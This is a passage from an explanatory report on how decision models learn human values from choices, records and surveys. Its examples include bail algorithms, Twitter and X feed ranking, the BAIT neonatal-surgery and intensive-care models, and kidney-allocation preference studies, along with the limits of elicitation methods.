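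Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting distortion omitted-payoff bias. They trained an algorithm on New York City records to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk judges had to consider under state law. In one simulation, following its predictions cut crime (their shorthand, which includes failing to appear) by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

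These gains would mean little if judges had accepted more missed court dates to prevent something worse. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked outcomes the algorithm had not been trained to predict. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, so judges were probably not accepting more missed court dates to prevent assaults. Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities in jail, but the researchers found that an algorithm could reduce those disparities and still achieve the gains.

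This is good evidence against two specific explanations, but analysts can't run the same check on an aim that the court's data doesn't record. If nobody recorded which defendants were caring for children, no analysis of the data can show whether the algorithm would have separated more families than the judges did. An analyst could ask the judges what else they were considering, and then start recording it.

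The economist Ashesh Rambachan later examined when observed decisions are enough to identify a mistaken prediction. The Jerusalem Post reports his finding that replacing some judicial decisions with algorithms could improve outcomes for defendants. Any test for such mistakes has to limit in advance which characteristics of a defendant a judge might care about for their own sake. Otherwise, some set of aims would justify almost any pattern of releases, and nobody could show that a judge had made a mistake.

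### Clicks and considered wishes

Social media companies rely on revealed preference on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger on a tweet for two minutes. The company's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when the newest posts came first, so by the standard of revealed preference, they preferred the ranking.

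Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this by asking users. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Because participants had chosen which accounts to follow, the difference between the sets reflects what the algorithm added to those choices.

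Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Milli and colleagues also found that the algorithm favoured tweets whose authors seemed angry, by 0.47 standard deviations, and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. After reading the algorithm's selection, users felt worse about their political opponents.

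These effects are modest, and the small overall preference for the algorithm's tweets suggests that engagement reveals something about what people want. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, since the algorithm had already helped determine which accounts people followed.

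The researchers then built a third timeline from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's considered wishes differed from their clicks, but following those wishes could leave users hearing less from people they disagree with. Because each timeline drew on only about twenty tweets, the results can't show whether users would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

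More recent evidence from a different test supports the broader finding. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked people about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to classify which values each post expressed. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with how strongly those values appeared in the feed, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

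Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302, but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a preregistered replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the evidence of a mismatch is much firmer for Democrats.

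How well people's behaviour matched their stated values also depended on the kind of behaviour. The posts that people liked and reposted correlated with their stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans. People often reply to a post because it annoys them. Twitter's algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to code the company published in 2023. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users therefore argue with posts they dislike and then see more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

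An engineer could not tell from engagement logs alone whether likes or replies better reflect what people value. Epstein and colleagues could tell because they had also asked people. If she used their finding to give likes more weight than replies, the feed would still depend only on behaviour, but her choice of weights would depend on what people said they valued.

### What people could choose from

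A choice is evidence about someone's values only in relation to the alternatives. Philosophers have objected that an observer can't identify those alternatives without knowing what the person believed, so preferences can't be purely a matter of behaviour. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that theorists must refer to people's mental states when describing the options they chose between, but argues that theorists can still treat the preferences themselves as patterns in behaviour.

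Records often omit the options a person chose from. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a reward inferred from incomplete data can reflect constraints that the analyst left out. If a commuter spends two hours on a bus because she can't afford a car, a model without data on income or car ownership may treat her choice as a preference for buses. A planner who relied on that model might conclude that the commuter would gain little from a faster route.

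Fear, like poverty, can make people's choices a poor guide to their values. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may have joined only because staying out seemed dangerous. Someone who concluded from the riot that the crowd wanted a new government could be wrong about most of the people in it.

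The bail records have this problem too. *Psychological AI* points out that American judges often require defendants to post money to go free, and those too poor to pay stay in jail. A list of who stayed in jail therefore reflects defendants' savings as well as judges' opinions of them. A model trained to imitate that list could learn to treat poverty as a reason for detention, even if no judge intended this.

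Suppose Daniel, the older of the two kidney patients, has turned down two kidneys because he couldn't afford the time off work. A model given only the refusals may infer that he is choosy and predict that he will refuse the next one. If the hospital asks him why, it may learn that he would accept a kidney if someone covered his lost wages.

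## How are values and preferences turned into a decision model?

A record of past choices often leaves out the other options a person had. In a choice experiment, researchers avoid this problem by inventing the cases. They describe each case with the same few factors, vary their values from case to case, and estimate from people's answers how much each factor mattered.

Economists have long used such methods to predict what consumers will choose. In *BAIT* (short for Behavioral Artificial Intelligence Technology), ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) used them in the Netherlands to model doctors' judgement. Their example is necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease that mostly affects very premature babies. Between 30% and 40% of premature babies who get it need emergency surgery and will die without it. Up to half may die during or soon after the operation, and more than three-quarters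 have lasting problems, such as delayed brain development. Doctors therefore have to recommend to the parents either surgery or comfort care, which relieves the baby's suffering but doesn't try to prolong life.

### Designing the cases

Two paediatric surgeons and two neonatologists, who specialise in newborns, began by choosing 14 factors that might affect the recommendation. Most were medical, such as birth weight, lung function and the prognosis from a brain scan. Two concerned whether the parents wanted surgery and how well doctors thought the parents could care for the child later. Each factor had two to four levels. For example, the pregnancy could have lasted 24, 26, 28 or 30 weeks, and the parents could favour comfort care, have doubts about surgery or favour surgery. The model could not give a weight to any factor that the four experts left out, however many colleagues answered the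 questions.

These levels can be combined in about 5.7 million ways. The researchers ruled out combinations that would rarely occur and used 35 of the rest as scenarios. In a good set of scenarios, the factors vary independently. If every heavier baby also had a better brain scan, the researchers couldn't tell which of the two had affected the doctors' decisions.

A good set also avoids questions with obvious answers. In the standard model for yes-or-no answers, the information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a yes. This is 0.25 when experts are evenly split and 0.09 when nine in ten agree, so a question that splits experts evenly gives nearly three times as much information per answer. To find questions that divide experts, the designer needs a rough estimate of the weights in advance, which can come from a pilot.

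### From answers to weights

Eleven neonatologists and four surgeons read the scenarios and said whether they would recommend surgery, which gave 525 answers. The researchers then fitted a logit model:

P(surgery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−V)), where V = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x describes the baby or the parents on one factor, each w is a weight, and c is a constant. V measures how strongly the case favours surgery, and experts split evenly when V is zero. This is the formula used for Maria's cake and fruit, with V as the difference in value between the two options and β set to 1. The probability allows for disagreement between experts and for anything else that the 14 factors don't explain. Other choice models, discussed in a later section, assume that people try to avoid regret or resist certain trade-offs.

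A computer searches for the weights that make the experts' answers as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If there were only one scenario and 12 of the 15 experts recommended surgery, the best estimate of P would be 0.8, so V would be ln(12/3), or about 1.4. Because the same weights have to fit all 35 scenarios, the computer looks for the best compromise among them.

Five factors made up about three-quarters of the total importance. The table shows how the odds of a recommendation to operate, P/(1 − P), change when each of these factors moves from its least to its most favourable level. Adding w to V multiplies the odds by exp(w).

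| Factor | Change | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy | 24 to 30 weeks | 2.859 | 17.4 |
| Prognosis from brain scan | bad to good | 2.782 | 16.2 |
| Birth weight | 500 to 1,500 grams | 2.507 | 12.3 |
| Parents' preference | comfort care to surgery | 2.154 | 8.6 |
| Other conditions present from birth | high impact to none | 1.752 | 5.8 |

Suppose 18% of experts would recommend surgery for a baby whose parents favour comfort care. The odds are 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. If the parents favoured surgery instead, the odds would be 8.6 times higher, at 1.89, and the share of experts recommending surgery would rise to 65%. If the parents were only doubtful, the weight would be 1.729 and the share would be 55%. Doubtful parents count nearly as much as willing ones, so most of the effect depends on whether the parents prefer comfort care. The change from favouring comfort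 care to favouring surgery also counts slightly more than a change from 24 to 28 weeks of pregnancy, which has a weight of 1.851.

The parents' preference made up 13% of the total importance. This share is the preference's largest possible effect, 2.154, divided by the sum of the largest possible effects of all 14 factors, about 16.6, so it depends on the ranges that the first four experts chose. The length of pregnancy had the largest share, 17%. If its range had stopped at 28 weeks and the weights had stayed the same, its share would have been 12%, less than that of the parents' preference.

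In the last step, the researchers show the doctors the results. The software gives the percentage of the group that would recommend surgery for a particular baby, and colours each factor green if it raised that percentage or red if it lowered it. Because each weight has a plain meaning, the doctors can object to one they think is wrong. A large weight for sex, for example, might have alarmed them because it would mean they treated boys and girls differently, but the weight was 0.020, indistinguishable from zero.

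### How well the model fits

On average, the model's predicted share of experts recommending surgery differed from the actual share by 4.5 percentage points. Each of the 15 experts accounted for 6.7 points, so the average error was smaller than one expert's vote. But the researchers measured this error on the same 35 scenarios they had used to estimate the weights. The model had 22 adjustable numbers to fit 35 percentages, so a close fit was likely even if the model would do worse on new cases.

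The model also predicted the group much better than it predicted individual experts. Its log-likelihood of −245 over 525 answers means it typically assigned a probability of about 63% to the answer an expert chose, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Independent tests would be especially useful because, as ten Broeke and colleagues declare, three of the five authors have ties to Councyl, the firm that sells the method, and two of them founded the firm. The other two authors, both clinicians in Groningen, declared no competing interests. In *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, an undated feature published by Delft University of Technology, Diemel writes that Councyl has "some ten paying customers" but doesn't name them. The university's holding company has invested in the firm.

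### Whose values the weights contain

The researchers used doctors' choices instead of asking them to explain their rules because people often find it hard to say why they made a decision, especially a moral one, and because fixed rules handle borderline cases badly. But experts can also misjudge risks, and the model would pass their errors on to its users. As one remedy, ten Broeke and colleagues suggest having a surgeon and a neonatologist discuss each scenario and answer together. They also describe BAIT as a forecast of what a group of experts would do, unlike a clinical guideline, which sets out what a doctor should do.

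The weights combine predictions with values. A doctor may hesitate to operate on a baby born at 24 weeks because she expects the baby to do badly, or because she thinks even a modest risk of severe disability counts heavily against surgery. Both reasons add to the weight for the length of pregnancy, and her answers don't show how much each contributes. If treatment improved these babies' outcomes, the weight would be out of date even though nobody's values had changed. The survey team in the kidney example avoided this by asking only about values and leaving the predictions to another model.

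This model's clearest advantage over one fitted to hospital records is that it gives the parents' wishes an explicit weight. Hospital data may not include those wishes in any usable form. However, the 15 clinicians judged cases with invented parents, and the researchers didn't ask any real ones, so the weight of 2.154 measures how far the clinicians defer to parents. It can't show what parents of such babies want, why they want it, or how much they think their wishes should count.

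The model's predictions can also be circular, because it uses the parents' own preference to help predict what a doctor would recommend to them. In the example above, the share of experts recommending surgery rises from 18% to 65% with no change in the baby's condition. A mother who heard that 65% of experts would operate might take this as independent medical advice, although much of it reflects what she had already told the doctors.

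### More doctors and real patients

Two years later, *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment across the Netherlands. Of the 109 specialists invited, 62 took part. The model was simpler, with one weight per factor that applied to each step up in level, and its average error on the scenarios was 5.8 points. The brain scan mattered most, with 20% of the total importance. Each step in the parents' preference multiplied the odds of recommending surgery by 1.91, so the two steps from comfort care to surgery multiplied them by about 3.6. With these weights, an 18% chance would rise to about 44% instead of 65%. Doctors again gave clear weight to what the parents wanted, but little to how well they thought the parents would cope.

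The answers also depended on which doctors the researchers asked. Surgeons recommended surgery in 62% of cases and neonatologists in 57%. Surgeons gave more weight to the baby's circulation, which may affect the chance of surviving the operation. Among the four hospitals with the most participants, recommendations for surgery ranged from 53% to 63%, although a few individuals could account for much of that difference.

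In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) compared two models with the decisions made for 40 real babies at the hospital in Groningen, 20 of whom had surgery and 20 comfort care. One was the nationwide model, and the other used only the answers of Groningen's experts. The local model agreed with the actual decision in 85% of cases and the nationwide model in 80%.

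These figures make the models look better than they are. The researchers used the same 40 babies to choose what percentage of experts would count as a yes, which was 76% for the local model and 89% for the nationwide one. With a simple majority as the cut-off, the nationwide model would have recommended surgery for at least three-quarters of the babies who received comfort care. One likely reason is that Groningen's doctors are less inclined to operate than their colleagues elsewhere. The clinicians who entered the data were also reviewing past cases whose outcomes were already known, which may have influenced how they judged a scan or a baby's progress.

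One or both models disagreed with the actual decision for nine babies, and six of them received the treatment their parents wanted. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that parents' wishes may count for more in practice than in the experiment. Nine cases are too few to settle this, but it makes sense that a doctor would respond more strongly to a parent in the room than to a parent's wishes written on a form.

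In a seventh case, the parents had told the doctors that they did not want their child to suffer, but the form had no place for this. The clinician who entered the case recorded their preference as unknown, which the software treats as neutral, and the nationwide model predicted that 91% of experts would advise surgery. The 14 factors also did not include infection. In another case, the parents wanted surgery but the doctors decided against it, partly because the baby had a severe infection that antibiotics were not controlling.

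Verhoeven and colleagues consider removing the parents' preference so that the model would describe only the medical case. This would avoid the circularity, but doctors would then have to weigh the parents' wishes without help from the model. They have kept the preference for now and plan a separate tool for parents. They describe the system as a proof of concept and intend to test it on new patients before doctors rely on it.

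### Decisions about life support

A newer version of BAIT applies to adults in intensive care. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, showed 25 invented patients to 36 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. With three options, the logit model gives each its own score, as in the general formula used for Maria's choices.

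After discussing the results of an earlier pilot with 23 doctors, the researchers revised the factors and replaced stories about patients with plain lists. Doctors had insisted that the expected length of stay would matter, but it had no detectable effect on their choices in the final experiment. This supports the case for estimating weights from choices, although the doctors may have found length of stay hard to interpret because the scenarios didn't include a diagnosis.

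The patient's or family's values had a large effect on the doctors' choices. The odds of continuing rather than withdrawing life support were about one twenty-seventh as high when the patient or family would probably find the expected disabilities unacceptable as when they would possibly find them acceptable. Thoral and colleagues point out that existing intensive care datasets don't contain the factors doctors use for these decisions, so a developer couldn't learn the weight of these values from them. Here too, only doctors answered. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, and Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the public and patient groups.

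### Comparing patients in pairs

BAIT's experts said yes or no to one patient at a time. When two patients compete for the same organ, researchers can ask which of them should have it. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that people choose i over j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logit model in another form. If pᵢ = exp(uᵢ), dividing the top and bottom by pᵢ gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))), so the difference between the two values replaces V.

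Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients and 100 judgements on each pair. People choose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times and B over C 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so A's score can be set at 1.00. The best estimates for B and C are then 0.57 and 0.40. These scores imply 64, 71 and 59 choices, compared with the actual 63, 72 and 58. The match isn't exact because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three results. A later section covers answers that are unstable or don't fit a single ranking.

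In one kidney exchange study, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission received 0.236. The scores describe how consistently people choose one patient over another, so they don't show that people thought saving the first patient was four times as important. Almost everyone might choose the first patient even if they thought the difference was slight.

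Freedman and colleagues tested whether the size of these gaps mattered. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, which kept the order but made the patients' scores almost equal. The simulated exchange matched nearly the same patients as before. Because the scores only broke ties, the matches depended almost entirely on their order. The gaps would matter if an exchange used them to decide whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others. The researchers refused to use the scores this way because they had never asked anyone that question.

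Using the online participants' choices to break ties most helped or harmed the patients who are hardest to match, those with blood type O or a donor of type AB. Other patients found a match about as often as before. A survey participant who prefers younger patients to older ones may not realise that this preference will mainly affect people with certain blood types.

### Letting people build their own models

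The kidney study and BAIT combined everyone's answers into one set of weights, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept a separate model for each person in *WeBuildAI*. They worked on the matching algorithm of a service that transports donated food on demand, which has to balance efficiency against equity. A short drive to a nearby shelter saves time, but a food bank further away may serve people in greater need. Each person with a stake in the service builds a model of their own views, and the models then vote on their behalf.

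Voting can give a different result from averaging. Suppose three people's models score two possible recipients of a load of bread. The first model gives the shelter 10 points and the food bank none, while the other two each give the shelter 4 and the food bank 5. The shelter wins on total points, 18 to 10, but the food bank wins by two votes to one. Voting prevents one person's strong preference from deciding the outcome and doesn't require assuming that a point means the same thing to everyone. But it also leaves out how strongly the first person prefers the shelter, even if they have good reason to care so much.

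Participants in *WeBuildAI* felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. This is encouraging, although a person can be confident in a model that would fail in a case she hasn't considered. Lee and colleagues report that participants came to understand algorithms better through taking part, and that the process made the procedure and the distribution of donations fairer. It also helped identify inconsistencies in how the organisation running the service made decisions. The people who supplied the values had a direct interest in the result, unlike the doctors in the BAIT studies. Lee and colleagues present the project as evidence that involving a community in this way is feasible, though they acknowledge that it is challenging.

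### Choosing the next question

The BAIT researchers fixed their scenarios before anyone answered. A computer can instead use each person's early answers to choose later questions, which machine learning researchers call active learning. In adaptive conjoint analysis, a version common in health research, patients first rank or rate the features of different treatments. The computer then builds choices around the features that matter most to them. If a patient ranks travel time last, for example, the computer can use the remaining questions to ask about survival and side effects. This takes fewer questions, but the computer may stop asking about a feature she would have cared about in a different combination.

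*A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, by van Til, Peay and colleagues, found 50 studies of tools that measure patients' preferences to support treatment decisions. These tools usually help a patient choose her own treatment, so her answers aren't averaged with other patients'. Adaptive conjoint analysis was the most common approach, with 16 studies, followed by the analytic hierarchy process with nine. In 45 of the studies, patients received information about their own preferences.

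It is much less clear that the tools improve decisions. The review found limited and mixed evidence of effectiveness. Only 13 of the 50 studies were experiments, nine of them randomised, and the comparisons ranged from ordinary care to another tool. Most studies reported that patients found the tools acceptable, although some tools were too complex.

### Interviews by language models

All these methods use a fixed list of factors, whether four experts wrote it or 100 members of the public did. Even an open question can influence which factors people suggest. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example when they asked people to propose attributes, and they acknowledge that this probably increased the number who named it.

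An interviewer can follow up on unexpected answers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes *GATE*, a framework in which a language model asks the questions and people can answer in their own words. Such a system could ask Daniel why he had refused two kidneys and follow up when he mentioned his lost wages. A choice experiment could reveal that lost wages mattered to him only if its designers had thought to include them.

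The researchers tested the approach with users and found what they called initial evidence that it was sometimes more accurate, and took users less effort, than giving the model labelled examples, having it choose which examples to ask about, or asking users to write their own instructions. They suggested that larger models might ask better questions, so these 2023 results may understate what current models can do. But the tasks were simpler than medical or legal decisions, which the paper leaves for future work.

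An analyst could use interview transcripts to choose the factors for a choice experiment, which would produce weights that anyone could inspect. A developer could also give a transcript to a language model and have it judge new cases directly. This would keep more of what the person said, such as the parents' wish that their child not suffer. But it would be harder to check, because a transcript doesn't assign a weight to each factor. With BAIT, a doctor can see that a baby's sex has a weight of almost zero.

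## What do elicitation methods miss or distort?

Choice experiments assume that people already have preferences that researchers can measure. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein have argued that people often construct a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the preference they construct.

Their best-known evidence is preference reversal. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. In experiments with bets like these, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people preferred to play the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Someone who chooses the safer bet but would sell it for $8 and the riskier one for $12 has given two answers that no single ranking explains. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of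 winning when they choose, and about the size of the prize when they name a price.

Researchers could ask people whether Ruth or Daniel should get the kidney, which is called choosing, or how long Daniel would need to have waited for the two to have an equal claim, which is called matching. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* notes that the two methods give different results in research on economic preferences, and recommends testing whether the same happens when people set priorities for AI. One clear advantage of matching is that people directly report the point at which they are torn, while a choice shows only which side of that point they are on.

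Defenders of elicitation can reply that a reversal doesn't show that people have no preferences. Hardly anyone would change sides if one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, so the wording probably matters most in close cases. An analyst can also ask the question both ways and trust the conclusions that agree. Learning from records doesn't avoid the problem, because the doctors who made the recorded decisions may also have constructed their preferences from whatever their forms emphasised.

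### Changing answers

If people construct preferences as they answer, they may give different answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this by asking members of the public to complete five online sessions, up to three days apart. In each session, they made 60 choices, each between two imaginary kidney patients. Eight features described each patient: dependants, years of life gained, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years waited and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

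The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. They departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

A rate of 20% is higher than it sounds, because even pure guessing would give a rate below 40%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would match her own most frequent answer more than 60% of the time. The true rate for the general public may be higher than 20%, because of the 1,410 people who took part, those who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious.

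People changed their answers more when they found a pair difficult, used many features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the logit model of choice predicts it even when a person's weights stay the same. If someone has a 95% chance of choosing patient A each time she sees a pair, two of her answers to that pair will differ about 10% of the time. If the chance is 60%, they will differ 48% of the time.

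People's priorities seemed to drift over time, which a model with fixed weights can't explain. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was only −0.12. The drift was clearest among 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. In three of four tests on this group, models trained on a single session made more errors as time went on.

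These people were also harder to predict. Models fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. With a language model fitted to everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If someone chooses patient A eight times out of ten, a model that always makes the same prediction for that pair will be wrong at least 20% of the time.

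### Reflection or noise

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow her new answer if she changed it after thinking harder about what matters, but ignore it if she was tired.

The data often fit more than one explanation. About half the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and looked only at the most important facts, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have started with a complicated view and worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Others used many features throughout, perhaps because they had not settled on a view yet, or because they believe that a decision this serious deserves fresh thought each time.

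When people's answers change, engineers can give more weight to recent choices or treat unusual answers as errors. Either method makes things worse if the analyst has misjudged why the answers changed. Keswani and colleagues think that researchers can't tell why from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. They suggest showing participants where they were inconsistent so they can say which answer they stand by.

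Instability matters less when the aim is to find a group's priorities, because random errors by different people partly cancel out. A shift that participants share would remain, so if tired participants all fell back on years of life gained, for example, that feature would look more important than they think it is. Hospital records hide the same instability, because a doctor decides about each patient once and nobody sees whether she would have decided differently on another day.

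### Priorities about the whole rule

Some answers may look inconsistent because the question leaves out what the person cares about. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people can have priorities about how a rule behaves across many cases, which a comparison of two patients can fail to reveal.

Suppose a rule has to allocate two kidneys, choosing each time between a patient from group R and a patient from group S. A woman wants each group to receive one kidney. Asked about the first choice alone, she can't say which patient she prefers, because she wants that kidney to go to whichever group doesn't get the second. Without knowing who gets the second, she has no reason to favor either patient, so she appears not to care who gets the first.

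Suppose she also has a slight preference for group R because her family belongs to it. Balance makes up 90% of her concern and family 10%. The table shows the scores for the four possible rules.

| First kidney | Second kidney | Balance | Family | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| R | S | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| S | R | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| S | S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each separate case, balance cancels out, leaving only her family preference, so she leans toward group R both times. An analyst who takes her answers at face value will give both kidneys to group R. That rule scores 0.10, although another rule would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out completely like this, no number of comparisons can reveal its weight, even if the analyst knows she might have such a priority.

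Choices in individual cases can also mislead when someone wants one group to receive only slightly more overall. Suppose a man wants group R to receive 55% of the kidneys and group S 45%. With two kidneys, the closest split is one each. But he thinks it slightly worse for group R to get nothing than for group S to get nothing, so he too leans toward group R in each case. The analyst again gives both kidneys to group R, although the man wanted a nearly even split.

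Many common ideas of fairness also depend on the whole rule. Flanigan and Si discuss ensuring that nobody receives too little in the long run, and treating patients alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity.

The proof assumes that a person considers all the ways the rest of the rule might work and gives no special weight to any of them, which real people may not do. For example, someone who believes that hospitals neglect group S might choose the group S patient every time to restore the balance. Her answers would contain some information about fairness, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a simple preference for group S. Flanigan and Si have not tested how people answer such questions.

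People can compare whole allocation policies instead of individual patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites studies in which people compared policies by their effects. A committee could also require balance between groups and use pairwise comparisons for everything else. But a real policy covers thousands of cases, so people can only compare summaries of policies, and somebody has to decide whether those summaries mention group R and group S.

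Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a formula, and then using comparisons to estimate only the weights. This would let the woman say that she wants each group served once. The method is still a proposal, and a description could be turned into the wrong formula, because even "balance" can have several reasonable ones.

### When people cannot decide

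Most pairwise surveys require an answer, which can hide whether a respondent is indifferent or conflicted. Flanigan and Si describe a person as indifferent if nothing she cares about favours either option, and conflicted if strong considerations favour each. In their example, someone choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, while someone choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers is conflicted. A standard choice model gives both people a probability near 50% of choosing either option.

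*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people answer when they don't have to choose. The study gave two groups 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. In the first group, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the second, 30% of answers were coin flips.

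When people had to choose between two patients, 83% of their answers favored the popular patient. Another group could flip a coin instead. Discarding that group's coin flips puts the popular patients' share at 89%, while counting each flip as half a vote for each patient puts it at 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that became coin flips would have gone to the popular patient. Many people therefore seem to have had a leaning that they preferred not to act on. McElfresh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including conflict between a patient's good and bad points, and a reluctance to "play god".

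To estimate the harm from forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five features. When the simulated people couldn't decide, they tossed a coin, followed their most important feature or picked the patient most like themselves. Flanigan and Si then estimated the weights as if every answer followed the standard choice model. The estimates were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

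The resulting decisions were much better than the weights. On average, they lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, which supports the view that forced comparisons are good enough in practice. But a low average can hide a large loss for an individual patient. The worst single decision lost 17% when people followed their most important feature, 21% when they tossed a coin and 39% when they favoured patients like themselves.

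Allowing "I cannot decide" also gives the analyst information. If someone chooses five extra years of kidney function over ten extra years of waiting, the analyst learns that she values a year of kidney function more than two years of waiting, but not how much more. If she can't decide, the analyst learns that she values the two about equally.

In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, software that learned from undecided answers came close to the true weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its total error was 0.014 on a scale that runs to 2. The error was 0.34 when the software discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 when the simulated people were forced to choose, even though they followed the standard model perfectly. Asking whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference to the speed of learning. Forcing a choice worked better only when they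 were undecided about nearly everything.

These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and the software chose each question to be as informative as possible. Real participants might click "I cannot decide" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Letting people report indecision instead of forcing a choice can be useful even though a hospital with one kidney has to give it to someone. A policy-maker who knows that most people are torn could use a lottery for those cases, or leave them to a committee.

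### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

A choice model usually adds up a patient's features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* used interviews with 20 members of the American public in 2024 to examine whether people reason this way. Each participant discussed which features should matter, then explained three choices between patients.

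Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, so a patient with two children had no stronger claim than a patient with one. A weighted sum that gives each child the same weight can't represent this, because it will count the first child too little, the second too much, or both.

For other participants, whether one feature mattered depended on another. Two said a patient's children mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Some participants ignored small differences. One disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time because it seemed minor, and decided based on years of life instead.

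Some of what people described is consistent with a weighted sum. One participant reported giving waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. With fixed weights, waiting time would also decide more of those cases, because the other differences were smaller. Analysts can handle thresholds by giving each level of a feature its own weight, as the first BAIT model did for parents' preferences, and interactions by adding a weight for each pair of features. But eight features form 28 pairs, so the model would need 36 weights, which is a lot to estimate from the 60 answers in one of Keswani and colleagues' sessions.

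While explaining their reasoning, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One said working hours should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant. A survey would have recorded the participants' choices but missed these changes of mind.

People's explanations in interviews may not describe what drove their choices. The intensive care doctors in Thoral and colleagues' study insisted that length of stay mattered, yet it had no detectable effect on their decisions. Most of the 20 participants said that assigning weights matched how they decided, but those asked for weights could give only a rough order of importance.

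### Models closer to how people think

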